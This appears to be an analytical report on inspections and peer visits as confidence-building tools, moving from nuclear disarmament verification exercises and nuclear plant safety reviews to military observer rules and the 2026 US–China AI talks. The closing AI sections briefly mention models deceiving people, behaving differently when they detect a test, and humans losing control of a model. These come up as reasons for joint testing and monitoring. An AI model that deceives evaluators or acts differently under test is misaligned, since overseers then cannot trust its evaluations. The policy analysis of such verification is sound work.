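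Shea had run the IAEA's office for the project and had reason to put the blame elsewhere, but the timing supports his account. Neither government had a legal duty to continue, so each could leave when its leaders lost interest. The scheme would have turned a voluntary offer into a permanent obligation, and both governments stopped just before they had to accept it. Scientists kept working on the AVNG and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

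### Peeling seals and missing floor plans

The British and Norwegian players found problems that would have been hard to foresee on paper. In the 2009 exercise, some seals peeled off the painted walls. Vehicles had so many openings that the inspectors could hardly seal them. The inspectors also could not seal shrouded tools that the hosts still needed for the dismantling, and a shroud might have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded box for smuggling material out. The hosts were short of staff, so inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

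Norway and the United Kingdom also warn hosts about answering requests one at a time, because answers that may be harmless individually can reveal a secret together. The two countries suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen the whole list.

In December 2010 the teams took their natural roles, with the British hosting at their Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Norwegians inspecting. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a much less satisfactory visit. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests but volunteer nothing. The hosts withheld the building's plans and would not explain how the storage container was made, so the inspectors could not work out how someone might smuggle material out of the building, or whether their seals and detector would work on the container.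 Fire and explosives rules cut the inspectors' time inside and made it harder to talk to one another.

The hosts' vague language caused misunderstandings about what the building was for, and the inspectors left without a full picture of it. But Norwegian participants told Plant that the exercise was a turning point because it convinced them that British worries about security were genuine. Guests who have seen the restrictions at work may find it easier to judge whether a later refusal is reasonable.

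Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be of much use for verification, since a cautious host will restrict them too heavily. The same risk applies to voluntary visits, because a host that improvises its rules will tend to refuse whatever it has not had time to think about. The two governments recommend long discussions beforehand, several preliminary visits and written procedures, which also protect visitors if the host becomes less friendly.

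The engineers improved the information barrier over the same years. By 2012 they had replaced the cobalt test with one for plutonium, and they tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then corrected the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples of known composition. Later they published the full design and software online. They still called the machine a research tool, and they had not shown how to interpret its results for an unknown object outside a laboratory.

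### More countries and more realistic sites

The United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) in 2014 to bring many more countries into this work. Its members divided the dismantling of a nuclear weapon into 14 steps. They began with steps six to ten, which cover the physical dismantling of the warhead and the monitoring around it, and later expanded to the other steps.

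France and Germany ran the partnership's first full exercise, NuDiVe, in September 2019 at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, although Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues, who helped to organise it, count 11 countries. The participants played inspectors, hosts or evaluators in a fictional nuclear-armed state, and the mock warhead contained another radioactive material in place of plutonium. The inspectors took measurements just before and after a simulated dismantling to check that nobody had diverted any of the material.

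The 2019 organisers focused on procedures and on how the teams dealt with each other. They repeated the exercise in April 2022 with more advanced measuring technology. Belgium had tested the instruments separately in 2019. *Results of the SCK CEN exercise for disarmament verification* describes how teams compared measuring techniques on reactor fuel containing up to 14% plutonium. The Belgian hosts knew exactly what was in the fuel, so they could tell which techniques gave the right answer. A dismantling exercise that uses substitute material tests how people behave, but it cannot provide that evidence about the techniques.

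Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States formed a smaller group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, in 2015. In October 2017 they held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. They used cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb, and followed realistic handling procedures. It was the first time the United States had joined countries without nuclear weapons in this kind of research.

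The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) explains that the players followed warheads from when they left active service until they reached the dismantling site. They also practised checking warheads that the host was keeping in service. A near-term agreement is more likely to involve such checks than the dismantling of a country's last ten bombs, but they are more awkward for the host, which has working weapons on the same site.

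Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that inspectors from countries with and without nuclear weapons worked successfully as one team. However, Plant notes that the four governments had not released a detailed account of the exercise, whereas Britain and Norway had released one of theirs. He also doubts that the four governments would pay to repeat it.

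The group ran another large exercise in 2024, with about 40 participants at a disused facility of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, this exercise added continuous monitoring to make sure the host was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons between visits. Earlier exercises had mostly rehearsed single inspections, which can't show what happens after the inspectors leave.

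### How much friendly exercises can prove

Exercises between friendly governments are good at finding practical problems that would also arise between rivals, such as seals peeling off a painted wall or a safety officer ordering everyone out of an explosives store. They also let countries without nuclear weapons learn inspection work without learning how to make a bomb. Plant thinks the early UK–Norway exercises achieved more by taking place at all than through their technical results, because many people had doubted that such cooperation was legal or safe.

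The exercises are much weaker evidence about cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom list moments in the 2009 exercise when the hosts could have diverted material or faked a measurement, but do not report any attempt. Both teams finished with high confidence, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the techniques and the site's security. The players had also become friendlier during the week. Researchers at King's College London, who later worked with the two governments on exercises for students, distinguish confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which rests on beliefs about someone's motives. The 2009 inspectors may have trusted their hosts more than the evidence justified.

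Organisers could use an exercise to help estimate a cheating host's chance of passing, the figure that matters most in the odds rule, by secretly telling some host teams to cheat and counting how often the inspectors notice. They would need to repeat the exercise many times with different people. A single success by an honest host gives no estimate of that chance.

Exercises with stand-in materials are also a poor test of secrecy. Cobalt-60 has no warhead design to reveal, so a host may agree to measurements that it would refuse on a real weapon. The American and British governments came closer to real conditions in 2011, when they used real fissile material in a detailed mock-up at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads. They could do so because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets, so their experience is a doubtful guide to what rivals would accept.

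Plant also questions what governments want from this research. Britain has made it central to its disarmament diplomacy, yet it reduced its own stock of warheads without letting anyone verify the cuts. He does not think the research was merely for show, because Britain did much of its most substantial work with the United States and said little about it. Still, a government can host exercises for years without letting anyone inspect a real warhead.

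Rival states have taken little part in this work since the Trilateral Initiative ended. Britain held a technical exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory at Mianyang before 2015, but almost nothing about it is public. Students from Russia joined some of the exercises in Norway. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired without a replacement. Mayhew and colleagues expect a United Nations group of experts on disarmament verification to start work in 2027.

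## Repeated reviews by invitation: nuclear power plants

The warhead exercises used mock weapons and mostly brought friendly governments together. Nuclear power plant operators go further by letting foreign experts look for real faults at working plants. The IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) run many of these reviews. The IAEA sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission when a government asks for one. WANO, which the industry founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, reviews its members in a regular cycle.

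Experts from rival states serve together on IAEA missions. Chinese and American experts were on the same team at a South Korean plant in autumn 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). In January 2025, almost three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia hosted a mission it had requested at its Novovoronezh plant. The team included British, French, Chinese and Iranian experts, according to Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP*.

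The IAEA started the programme in 1982, after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and sent its first team, to South Korea, in 1983. In 2023 it put the total at 218 missions to 37 countries. It had sent six to eight missions a year in the late 2010s, but only seven in the about two years before the 2023 count. At those rates, the total was probably between 230 and 245 by late 2026.

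### An IAEA mission to Borssele

Borssele is a Dutch plant with one reactor and about 400 workers. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS (2023), requested a mission there and later published the findings.

The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* (2021) sets out the usual timetable. A government writes to the agency 18 to 24 months before the mission. About a year before it, IAEA staff visit the plant for two to four days to agree on its scope and explain their methods. The plant then assesses itself and sends the reviewers an information package at least a month before they arrive. The plant, its owner or the regulator pays for the review.

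The host can narrow the scope, but the Dutch accepted all ten standard areas, from leadership and maintenance to radiation protection and emergency planning. They also added an optional one on how the plant uses risk calculations. The 18-day mission ran from 23 January to 9 February 2023. The team had 12 experts from ten countries, led by IAEA staff. Most worked for other nuclear operators, and one came from Japan's regulator. Two observers came from plants in Belgium and Mexico.

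OSART reviewers generally spend more than half their time watching people work. They also read documents, interview staff and compare notes at daily meetings. A senior employee of the plant attends these meetings to clear up misunderstandings, and the team leader briefs the plant manager every day. The host can comment on the draft, but the IAEA writes the final report. In Wuhan, by contrast, the hosts and visitors had to agree on their findings.

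The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2025) on Borssele illustrates what such a team notices. The plant had met its target of completing at least 95% of mandatory training. But the reviewers found that 28 field operators had not had refresher training in emergency procedures, and that four of the people who would direct the site in an emergency had missed a yearly course. They also saw workers without eye protection and fire doors left open.

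The team sorted its main findings into three kinds.

| Finding | Meaning | Number | Resolved by May 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The plant falls short of IAEA safety standards | 3 | 2 | Stop staff using unauthorised operating documents |
| Suggestion | The plant could do better, but the problem is not directly a failure to meet the standards | 8 | 6 | Find and fix leaks sooner |
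| Good practice | The plant does something markedly better than others, and they could copy it | 6 | Not applicable | An alarm system that brings help quickly to a worker in trouble |

The first two kinds can be hard to tell apart. For example, the team classed its finding on the missed training as a suggestion, although it cited an IAEA requirement that only qualified and competent people do work that may affect safety.

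Four people returned for five days in May 2025, 27 months after the first visit. They judged that the plant had resolved eight of the 11 issues and had made satisfactory progress on the other three. An OSART report becomes public 90 days after the IAEA delivers it unless the host country objects, so a government can keep an embarrassing report private.

### WANO's reviews and what changed after Fukushima

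*Safety seven years on*, by WANO's chief executive, Prozesky, describes WANO's work after the Fukushima accident. When it was written, WANO had more than 130 members running over 460 nuclear units. Its review teams consist largely of people from other operators, and they too look for strengths and areas for improvement. WANO gives its report to the operator and does not publish it. It also gives the plant an overall mark in confidence, though operators with the top mark sometimes announce it.

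WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so a weak performer mainly faces pressure from its peers. That pressure can be strong in the United States, where the industry's own reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), rates plants from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

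Even so, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the US regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the chief executive left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted. WANO has a harder task because its members answer to many different regulators and insurers.

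The Fukushima accident in 2011 exposed a gap in reviews that concentrated on plants. The head office of TEPCO, the plant's operator, had put off acting on an estimate that a tsunami could be much higher than the plant's defences. A visitor watching the control room would have had little chance of discovering that decision. WANO's members voted unanimously for changes, and WANO (2015) promised that by 2018 every member would have a review of how its headquarters affects safety.

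WANO also moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Prozesky describes new checks on emergency plans, since WANO had previously concentrated on preventing accidents rather than limiting the damage. NS Energy reported that from 2014 the criteria also covered attitudes such as tolerance of risk, from the board of directors down to the mechanics. WANO now assesses its own offices every four years too, though only internally.

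### The dispute over confidential reports

In June 2012, WANO's president at the time, Vladimir Asmolov, said it should publish its reviews to improve transparency. Jacques Regaldo, who became WANO's chairman the following year, disagreed. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he told NS Energy. He argued that confidentiality builds trust among members. WANO did not start publishing its reviews, and in 2018 it still described transparency mainly as sharing information among its members (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

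Regaldo's argument is plausible. A shift supervisor who would admit to a foreign colleague that people routinely skip a check may say nothing if the admission could end up in a newspaper. But people who live near the plant also have an interest in knowing about the skipped checks, and confidentiality leaves them relying on an association of operators to make its members act on the problem.

The Borssele report is some evidence against strict secrecy. The reviewers published specific and unflattering details, and still described the staff as "very open and frank". But they could not know what the staff had kept back. The best test would be to compare WANO and OSART reviews of the same plant at about the same time, to see whether WANO's confidential review found more. Outsiders cannot do this because they cannot read WANO's review.

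WANO could make a smaller concession by publishing the date of each review, the number of problems found and the share resolved at the follow-up. This would not reveal who had said what, but the public could at least identify operators that repeatedly failed to fix their problems. But operators might argue with reviewers over the number of problems recorded.

### Whether reviews make plants safer

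The IAEA's main evidence for its reviews is that operators act on its advice. In 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, its teams found that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 97% of the issues, even though the IAEA tells hosts that acting on the findings is "entirely discretionary". This doesn't show that accidents became less likely.

The measure is also generous, since Borssele would score 100% on it with three issues still open. One was radiation protection, where the plant still had trouble controlling contamination and had twice found some outside the controlled area. Equipment problems had also led to several shutdowns. All four members of the follow-up team had taken part in the first mission, so they understood the original findings well, but they were also judging the results of their own advice.

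After the mission, Borssele's managers reported more minor events and fewer high-risk ones. A successful review might produce this pattern, since staff who take safety seriously tend to report more small problems. But the plant had begun a large improvement programme in 2021, two years before the IAEA team arrived, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Managers keen to improve were also probably more willing to welcome reviewers.

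This selection problem affects the whole OSART programme. Governments choose when to invite a team and which plant it reviews, so the reviewed plants may differ from the rest in ways that also affect safety. By October 2021 France had hosted 32 missions, the United States nine and India one. These differences do not show that India's plants were less safe, or that American operators were hiding problems, since INPO already reviewed the American operators.

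After Fukushima, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, urged every country with nuclear power plants to host a mission within three years, as NucNet reported. He could not compel them, and the IAEA's list in October 2021 still showed no mission to Argentina since 1997 or to South Korea since 2007.

WANO largely avoids this problem by reviewing all its members, but that leaves almost no unreviewed plants for comparison. TEPCO belonged to WANO, and Japan had hosted OSART missions since 1988, so the reviews did not guarantee safety. But one accident is not enough to conclude that they had no effect.

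Serious accidents are too rare to show whether reviews reduce the risk. Suppose one happens in every 5,000 years of reactor operation. The world's roughly 440 reactors would then have one about every 11 years. If reviews halved the risk, the expected number of accidents over 25 years would fall from about two to about one, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Researchers could learn more from common events such as unplanned shutdowns. WANO's cycle gives operators less choice over when a review happens, so a fall in shutdowns after reviews at many plants would be better evidence than a fall after visits that operators timed themselves.

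In a related scheme, governments review one another's national reports on nuclear safety. When the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed participants, 30 of 32 respondents called the scheme effective at encouraging countries to describe and acknowledge problems. Participants may rate it too generously, but they see what their colleagues admit.

There is therefore better evidence that the reviews help plants find and fix particular faults than that they prevent disasters. Fixing many small faults probably makes a disaster less likely, but neither the IAEA's figures nor the record at Borssele shows by how much.

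### Why operators let their peers in

Operators can accept these visits partly because reviewers need to see few secrets. The standard OSART review areas include training and chemistry but not the plant's defences against attack. The Dutch plant would also lose no customers if a Mexican observer's plant adopted its way of storing chemicals.

An accident at one plant can also hurt operators everywhere. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors by the end of 2022. A well-run company therefore has a selfish reason to help a badly run one on another continent.

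OSART observers come from plants that expect to host a mission, and an engineer who reviews another WANO member knows that a team will visit her own employer within a few years. If she exaggerates faults or gossips about them, she can expect the same treatment. But she might also overlook faults in the hope that her own plant's reviewers will do the same. The IAEA reduces this risk by putting its own staff in charge of each OSART team.

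### How far this carries over to AI companies

AI companies have much more to lose than nuclear operators from letting their peers in. A rival's engineer who learned how a company trains its models could use the method at their own company without copying any files. Reviews could avoid some of this risk by starting with how a company handles incidents or decides to delay a release, much as OSART teams study how people run a reactor. The companies already share some of this information in writing. Brookings describes a voluntary G7 scheme, launched in February 2025, through which AI developers report how they manage risks and can learn from one another's practices.

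Reviewers would also need an agreed standard. OSART teams compare a plant with the IAEA's safety standards, so they can point to a specific requirement that it has missed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published their own policies for managing severe risks from frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies share many elements, such as testing whether a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, and could become the basis for a standard. Until then, a visitor from one company might only be able to report that another does things differently.

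The argument from shared harm applies partly to AI companies. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, which gives each company a reason to help the others prevent one. A smaller failure might send customers to a competitor. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason to review one another's precautions against catastrophes than to review one another's everyday reliability.

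Belfield, who compares the governance of AI with that of nuclear technology, thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies. Reciprocal reviews would be easy to organise among so few companies, but there would be few reviewers who do not work for a direct competitor. The Borssele nuclear plant, by contrast, could draw on operators from nine other countries.

Reciprocity also works only if companies care enough about future reviews. As an invented example, suppose a company could gain 3 by misusing what it learned on one visit, but would then be shut out of later rounds, each worth 1 to it at the time. If it values each round at 80% of the one before, starting at 0.8 for the next, the future rounds are worth 4 in total, so misuse would leave it worse off. If it values each round at half of the one before, starting at 0.5, they are worth only 1, so it would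 gain from misuse. A nuclear operator expects to run the same reactor for decades, so it is probably closer to the first case. An AI company is closer to the second if it thinks a lead of a few months could decide the market.

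## Reciprocity: exercise observers, US–China military visits and the AI talks of 2026

Nuclear operators can expect return visits because they run similar plants and belong to the same association. Armies that see each other as possible enemies find it harder to agree on what a host should get in return for a visit. European governments resolved this for large military exercises by making it mandatory to invite observers, which had been voluntary. The United States and China never agreed on such a rule, and they carried their dispute over unequal access into their 2026 talks on AI.

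### How inviting observers became compulsory

An army preparing to invade looks much like an army on exercise, since both move troops, fuel and ammunition towards a border. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, agreed to give three weeks' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Hosts would invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and would decide how many came and on what conditions.

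NATO countries invited observers more often than the Soviet Union and its allies did. In September 1981, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise called Zapad-81 ("West-81") near Poland, where a mass trade union movement was challenging the communist government. Soviet officials announced the exercise without giving the number of troops, an omission the Reagan administration later listed among Soviet breaches of international commitments. The exercise gave Western governments reason to want firmer rules.

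In Stockholm in September 1986, the same 35 states made the invitations compulsory. From 1987, a host had to invite up to two observers from every other state to any exercise with at least 17,000 troops. The states lowered this threshold to 13,000 in 1992. The Soviet Union also agreed in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory at short notice, which it had long refused to do.

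Under the Vienna Document, which sets the current rules, observers receive maps and daily briefings, watch the main units and can talk to commanders and soldiers. They may bring binoculars and cameras if the host approves the equipment. The host guides them around the area and can keep them out of restricted sites, so they see the general course of an exercise but not everything that happens around it.

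Now that invitations are compulsory, a state planning an attack has to invite observers just as a peaceful one does, so an invitation is hardly evidence of good intentions. Failing to invite observers is much stronger evidence of bad intentions than it was before, because it breaks a promise.

States can avoid the duty to invite observers by keeping an exercise below the troop threshold, or appearing to. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, 300 fewer than would have required observers, but several NATO governments believed the true total across linked exercises was far higher. Russia has also held large drills that it said were a surprise to the troops involved. The rules exempt such drills from observation unless they last more than three days.

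### American officers at Zapad 2025

Belarus declared about 7,000 troops on its territory for Zapad 2025, its September exercise with Russia, which was too few to oblige it to invite observers. It invited them anyway, and on 15 September two American officers watched the drills at a training ground near Borisov. Officers from more than 20 other countries also came, including the NATO members Turkey and Hungary. The Belarusian defence minister greeted the Americans personally and told them they could look at whatever interested them.

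The visit came less than a week after Russian drones flew into Poland, which closed its border with Belarus during the exercise. It also came days after Belarus freed 52 prisoners and the United States eased sanctions on the country's state airline. The invitation was therefore better evidence that Belarus wanted to improve relations with Washington than that the exercise was harmless.

The Americans could check what was happening on the range in front of them. But the next day President Vladimir Putin said that 100,000 troops were taking part in the whole exercise, most of whom must have been in Russia. Observers at a small, open exercise in one country may not see the much larger exercise it belongs to.

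### Visits between the American and Chinese militaries

The United States and China have no equivalent of the Vienna Document, so each visit depends on the state of their relations. Congress also restricted visits in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000, which barred the defence secretary from approving any exchange that would endanger national security through "inappropriate exposure" of Chinese officers to 12 areas. These include nuclear operations, surveillance, military space operations and Defense Department laboratories. Congress exempted search and rescue and humanitarian work.

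In October 2005 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, became the first foreigner known to have visited the headquarters of China's missile force. Its commander assured him that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. China had made that pledge publicly since 1964, so he learned little about its plans. He had also wanted to see a command centre in the Western Hills outside Beijing, but his hosts refused. Still, they had broken with a long habit of secrecy by letting him into the headquarters.

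His successor, Robert Gates, went to the same headquarters in January 2011. The Chinese military flew a new stealth fighter hours before Gates met President Hu Jintao on that trip. Gates said the civilian leaders had seemed surprised by the test. If he was right, he learned more from their surprise than from the tour, because it suggested that Hu's assurances might not reflect what the armed forces were doing.

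The two militaries also showed each other their aircraft carriers. Chinese officers watched three American carriers exercise near Guam in 2006, and in 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel toured the Liaoning, then China's only carrier. That summer China sent four ships to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii every two years. The 1999 law kept the Chinese crews out of advanced combat training. China also sent an uninvited fifth ship, which gathered intelligence from outside American territorial waters. The American commander in the Pacific pointed out that China objected when American ships did the same near its coast.

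China took part in RIMPAC again in 2016, with five ships. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew its invitation to that summer's exercise because China had put missiles on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Congress then barred China from RIMPAC until it had removed the weapons, stopped building up islands there, and behaved well in the region for four years.

Both governments have treated contact as a favour they can withdraw. China suspended military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It cancelled talks between commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The militaries resumed contact only after the two countries' presidents met in November 2023. Suspending visits is an easy way to protest, but it cuts off contact when each side most needs to know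 what the other is doing.

American officials complained for years that China did not give them access to comparable sites in return. Their delegations kept seeing the same few model units, with well-drilled soldiers and new barracks, while Chinese delegations toured working American bases and ships. The Americans also often learned only shortly before a trip what their hosts would let them see.

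Chinese officers replied that the Americans had imposed the restrictions themselves. In 2010 General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the general staff, named the 1999 law as one of three obstacles to military relations, along with arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance by American ships and aircraft near China. Both sides' complaints about access are fair, because American law kept Chinese visitors away from the subjects from which they would have learned the most, and Chinese hosts often withheld even routine sights that would have revealed little.

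### Chinese arguments about transparency

Chinese writers have argued that equal openness favours the stronger side. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, argued that uncertainty about the size and location of China's small nuclear force helped to protect it from a first strike. To take an invented example, if two countries each revealed where 20 of their missiles were, a country with 1,000 missiles would expose 2% of its force, while a country with 100 would expose 20%.

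The stronger country may even gain from openness, because a display of strength can deter an attack. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security supports Li's reasoning. But the argument works better for the location of missiles than for the size of a military budget, and it has become less persuasive as China has built more missiles and a navy with more ships than the US Navy.

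Chinese officials also hold that a state should explain its intentions before it reveals its capabilities. Their usual example is China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Americans tend to reply that a government can change its intentions overnight, while a fleet takes years to build, and that a state can easily make declarations it doesn't mean. But seeing equipment doesn't settle what a state intends either, as the visits to Russian and American biological sites showed.

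The third Chinese argument is that the two countries should build trust by repairing their political relations before they open bases, because visitors from a country that arms Taiwan and sends spy planes along China's coast are likely to be gathering intelligence. But each side might then wait indefinitely for trust that it could gain only by seeing the other's bases.

Some Chinese authors argue that, at least for AI, cooperation need not wait for trust. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rebuilding trust before cooperating is logical but "the order is wrong". Dong points out that the Cold War powers used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections precisely because they distrusted each other. Sun Chenghao of the same centre said in September 2026 that an alert system for AI incidents would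 require the US and China to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to establish "strategic mutual trust" first (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### The AI talks of 2026

The two governments had met formally about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting had a poor result because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats and political officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both delegations, saying they came from diplomatic and White House offices and lacked the skill to test frontier models or the authority to govern them. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should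 control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi restarted the talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from groups such as criminals and terrorists. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), Bessent thought China was interested in such guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Chinese government announced an official dialogue but gave no details of what it would cover (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

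On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and the Chinese one still calls it AI.

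The governments did not say which incidents they would report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

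An alert channel requires less of both governments than a visit, because the sender decides what to report and nobody enters a building. But the government that receives an alert cannot check it. It may also read too much into silence, since the other government might not report an incident that it wants to keep secret, considers too minor or does not know about.

Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing, and a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).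 On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

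Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It resembles the statements of intentions, without access to capabilities, that Chinese officials have long asked for in military relations. It could still be useful if both leaders give orders to match it, but outsiders could not tell from the statement whether they had. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

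### Proof, technical exchange or arms control

Dong's proposal goes furthest towards letting outsiders check claims about AI. Before release, developers would test a model's most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people, and third parties could repeat the tests. After release, computers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

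Dong blames both governments for the lack of progress. American institutions write most of the standards for judging American companies' models, so officials in Beijing cannot separate the standards from the companies' interests. Officials in Washington are not much reassured by a safety pledge that nobody outside China has verified. Dong therefore wants the two sides to design the tests together and to repeat them, since developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

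The proposal would reduce how much each side has to take on faith, but a reliable record of one model's activity cannot show that its developer has no other model. The Soviet display at Shikhany had the same gap. Dong concedes that the two sides would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from. But the seismologists at Semipalatinsk set up their stations before their governments trusted each other, which supports Dong's view that monitoring can come before trust.

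Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants to start more modestly, with technical exchanges. At the October discussion in Washington that China Daily covered, he suggested exchanges on how to assess the risk that humans lose control of a model and how to test a model that may have detected the test. He also asked how to build closed test environments that would contain such models.

MacCarthy and Schonander take up Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a precaution because it thinks it wise, not in exchange for something the other does. They want regular meetings between government specialists, with no bargaining over chips or access to models. This would avoid the arguments over whether each side got equal value that damaged military visits. But a country that expects nothing in return has little leverage if the other side sends diplomats instead of specialists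 and learns without sharing.

Chinese experts put more weight on reciprocity. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants mutual exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation methods and red teaming. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" reviews that the United States alone defines. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University recommends joint discussions of safety testing and confidence-building measures for military AI. Xiao also reports that unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts have continued through the recent tensions.

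James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who rejected arms control at the same discussion, said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought they could more realistically discuss standards, principles and guidelines. His objection is strong against a treaty limiting AI but weaker against visits and shared tests, which could supply some of the missing data without requiring either side to accept a limit.

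Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. He also wanted the talks to stay official, because Chinese participants need approval from top leaders. A private visit to a laboratory is therefore less promising than it was for Velikhov and Cochran, although they too depended on Gorbachev's personal approval.

### No agreed visit or joint test

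By early December 2026, neither government had announced a visit by the other's experts to an AI laboratory or a joint test of a model. The closest step was a planned exchange of best practices for testing, which officials can hold in a conference room without showing each other any test results.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model Claude Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Anthropic announced Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws, in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. By July these included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

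A dispute over copying makes it harder for the companies to agree. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "distillation", which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless. Visiting testers also need to collect a model's answers, so a company that fears distillation would want to limit how many questions they asked and what they took home.

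The two governments would also struggle to name a host. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. CAISI has the US government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot order a laboratory to admit visitors. Bessent has Trump's authority to lead the talks but only a small staff at the Treasury. In China, several ministries share responsibility, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

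Even an equal exchange of model tests would benefit China more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, so American experts can download and test them without an invitation. The leading American models are closed, so a Chinese institute would gain access it could not otherwise get. To offer something comparable, a Chinese company would have to show unreleased models, training data or its safety procedures.

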